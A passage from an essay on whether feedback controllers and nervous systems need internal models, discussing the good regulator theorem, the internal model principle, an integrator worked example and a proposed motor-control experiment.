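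Blom also pointed out that engineers do not consider feedback essential to control. They prefer to avoid it where they can, because a system without feedback cannot become unstable. But control without feedback works only if the machine never changes and little disturbs it, which is seldom true of an animal.

Experiments give better evidence of prediction than high jumping does. In 1994 Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi had people reach for targets while holding a robot arm that pushed on the hand with a force that depended on the hand's velocity. The reaches were bent at first but straightened with practice. When the robot unexpectedly stopped pushing, the reaches bent the opposite way. The people had evidently begun to counter the push before they could feel it. With no push to counter, a loop with fixed settings would have kept the reaches nearly straight.

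A supporter of PCT could reply that practice had changed the reference values for the reach, so that the hand aimed to one side. But the new values would have to mirror the robot's pattern of forces. The nervous system would then have stored a description of a particular disturbance, which Powers's basic loop does not require.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

Two theorems seem to show that such loops need a model. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published one in 1970, in "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They called a regulator a model if the state of the system determines the regulator's response. For example, a caretaker might keep a building comfortable by turning on the heating in cold weather, doing nothing in mild weather and turning on a fan in hot weather. If only one response works in each kind of weather, a perfect caretaker must always give that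 response, and so counts as a model in this sense.

Their proof does not establish what the title claims, because it covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Suppose that opening the windows works just as well as the fan in hot weather. A caretaker who tosses a coin to choose between them keeps the building equally comfortable, but the weather no longer determines what the caretaker does. This caretaker is therefore not a model in the theorem's sense, although the simplest caretaker is.

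This is a weak notion of a model, even for the simplest regulators. The caretaker cannot use a list of three pairs to forecast tomorrow's weather or work out what would happen if the heating broke. Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model.

Virgo and colleagues proved a different theorem that applies to every good regulator. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable situations that the agent and its environment never leave once in it. For example, a thermostat might switch a heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19, with the room warming by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cooling at the same rate when it is off.

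| Heater | Room | One minute later |
|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | On, 20 |
| On | 20 | Off, 21 |
| Off | 21 | Off, 20 |
| Off | 20 | On, 19 |

These four situations lead only to one another. An observer can therefore interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. Each new reading changes these supposed beliefs consistently. Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can always find such an interpretation of a good regulator, and that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the machine.

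Their example of a trivial case is a doorstop. It has only one state, so its one belief, that the door is where it should be, never changes. A detective ruling out suspects is at the other extreme, with beliefs that depend on every new clue. The theorem covers both, so it cannot be used to determine whether an animal is more like the doorstop or the detective.

### What an integrator contains

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham's internal model principle of 1976 applies to controllers that remove the error completely and keep doing so even if the machine they control changes slightly. In a linear system, such a controller must be able to generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance.

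An integrator illustrates this. Take p = o + d and do/dt = k(r − p), with a reference value of 10 and a constant disturbance of −20. The output grows until it reaches 30, where the error is zero. The constant disturbance follows the rule dd/dt = 0, and when the error is zero, the controller's output follows the same rule, do/dt = 0. In this sense, the integrator contains a model of the disturbance. The proportional controller from the dark hallway has no such rule, which is why it settled 0.59 below the reference value at a gain of 50.

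The integrator's only model is the assumption that the disturbance will stay constant, and this assumption is the same for a headwind, a hill or a trailer. The table shows how well an integrator with a gain of 5 per second and no delay counteracts other disturbances.

| Disturbance | Error that remains | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | The integrator is enough |
| Drifts at 2 cm/s | 0.4 cm | A second integrator |
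| Swings 2 cm each way every 2 seconds | Swings about 1.1 cm each way | An oscillator with the same period |

An oscillator tuned to the swing is a richer model because it encodes the frequency of this particular disturbance, but it still doesn't represent what is swinging.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, describe the assumptions of a later, more abstract version of the principle. The whole system must reach its target states and stay there, and while it does so, the controller must run without using what it senses. The integrator meets this condition once a constant disturbance is fully balanced. It never meets it in a gusty wind, because it has to keep reacting. Baltieri and colleagues note that many practical controllers fail the condition for this reason.

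These assumptions yield a model of the whole system, including the controller. The theorem yields a model of the environment alone only under the further assumption that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify.

They also showed that any controller that meets the conditions can be interpreted as an unusual kind of Bayesian reasoner, one that considers what is possible without assigning probabilities and whose observations never change its beliefs. The settled integrator fits this description because, under this interpretation, it already believes that the disturbance will stay the same, and nothing it senses contradicts that. Calling this inference is mathematically correct, but people usually mean something very different when they say that the brain predicts the world.

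An experiment could show whether a person has anything richer than an integrator. The person would use a handle to hold a cursor steady against a hidden disturbance that pushed it back and forth in a regular rhythm, and the screen would then go blank without warning. If the person worked like an integrator, the handle would stop where it was, because there would be no error to respond to. If the hand kept moving back and forth in time with the disturbance, the person must have stored the rhythm.
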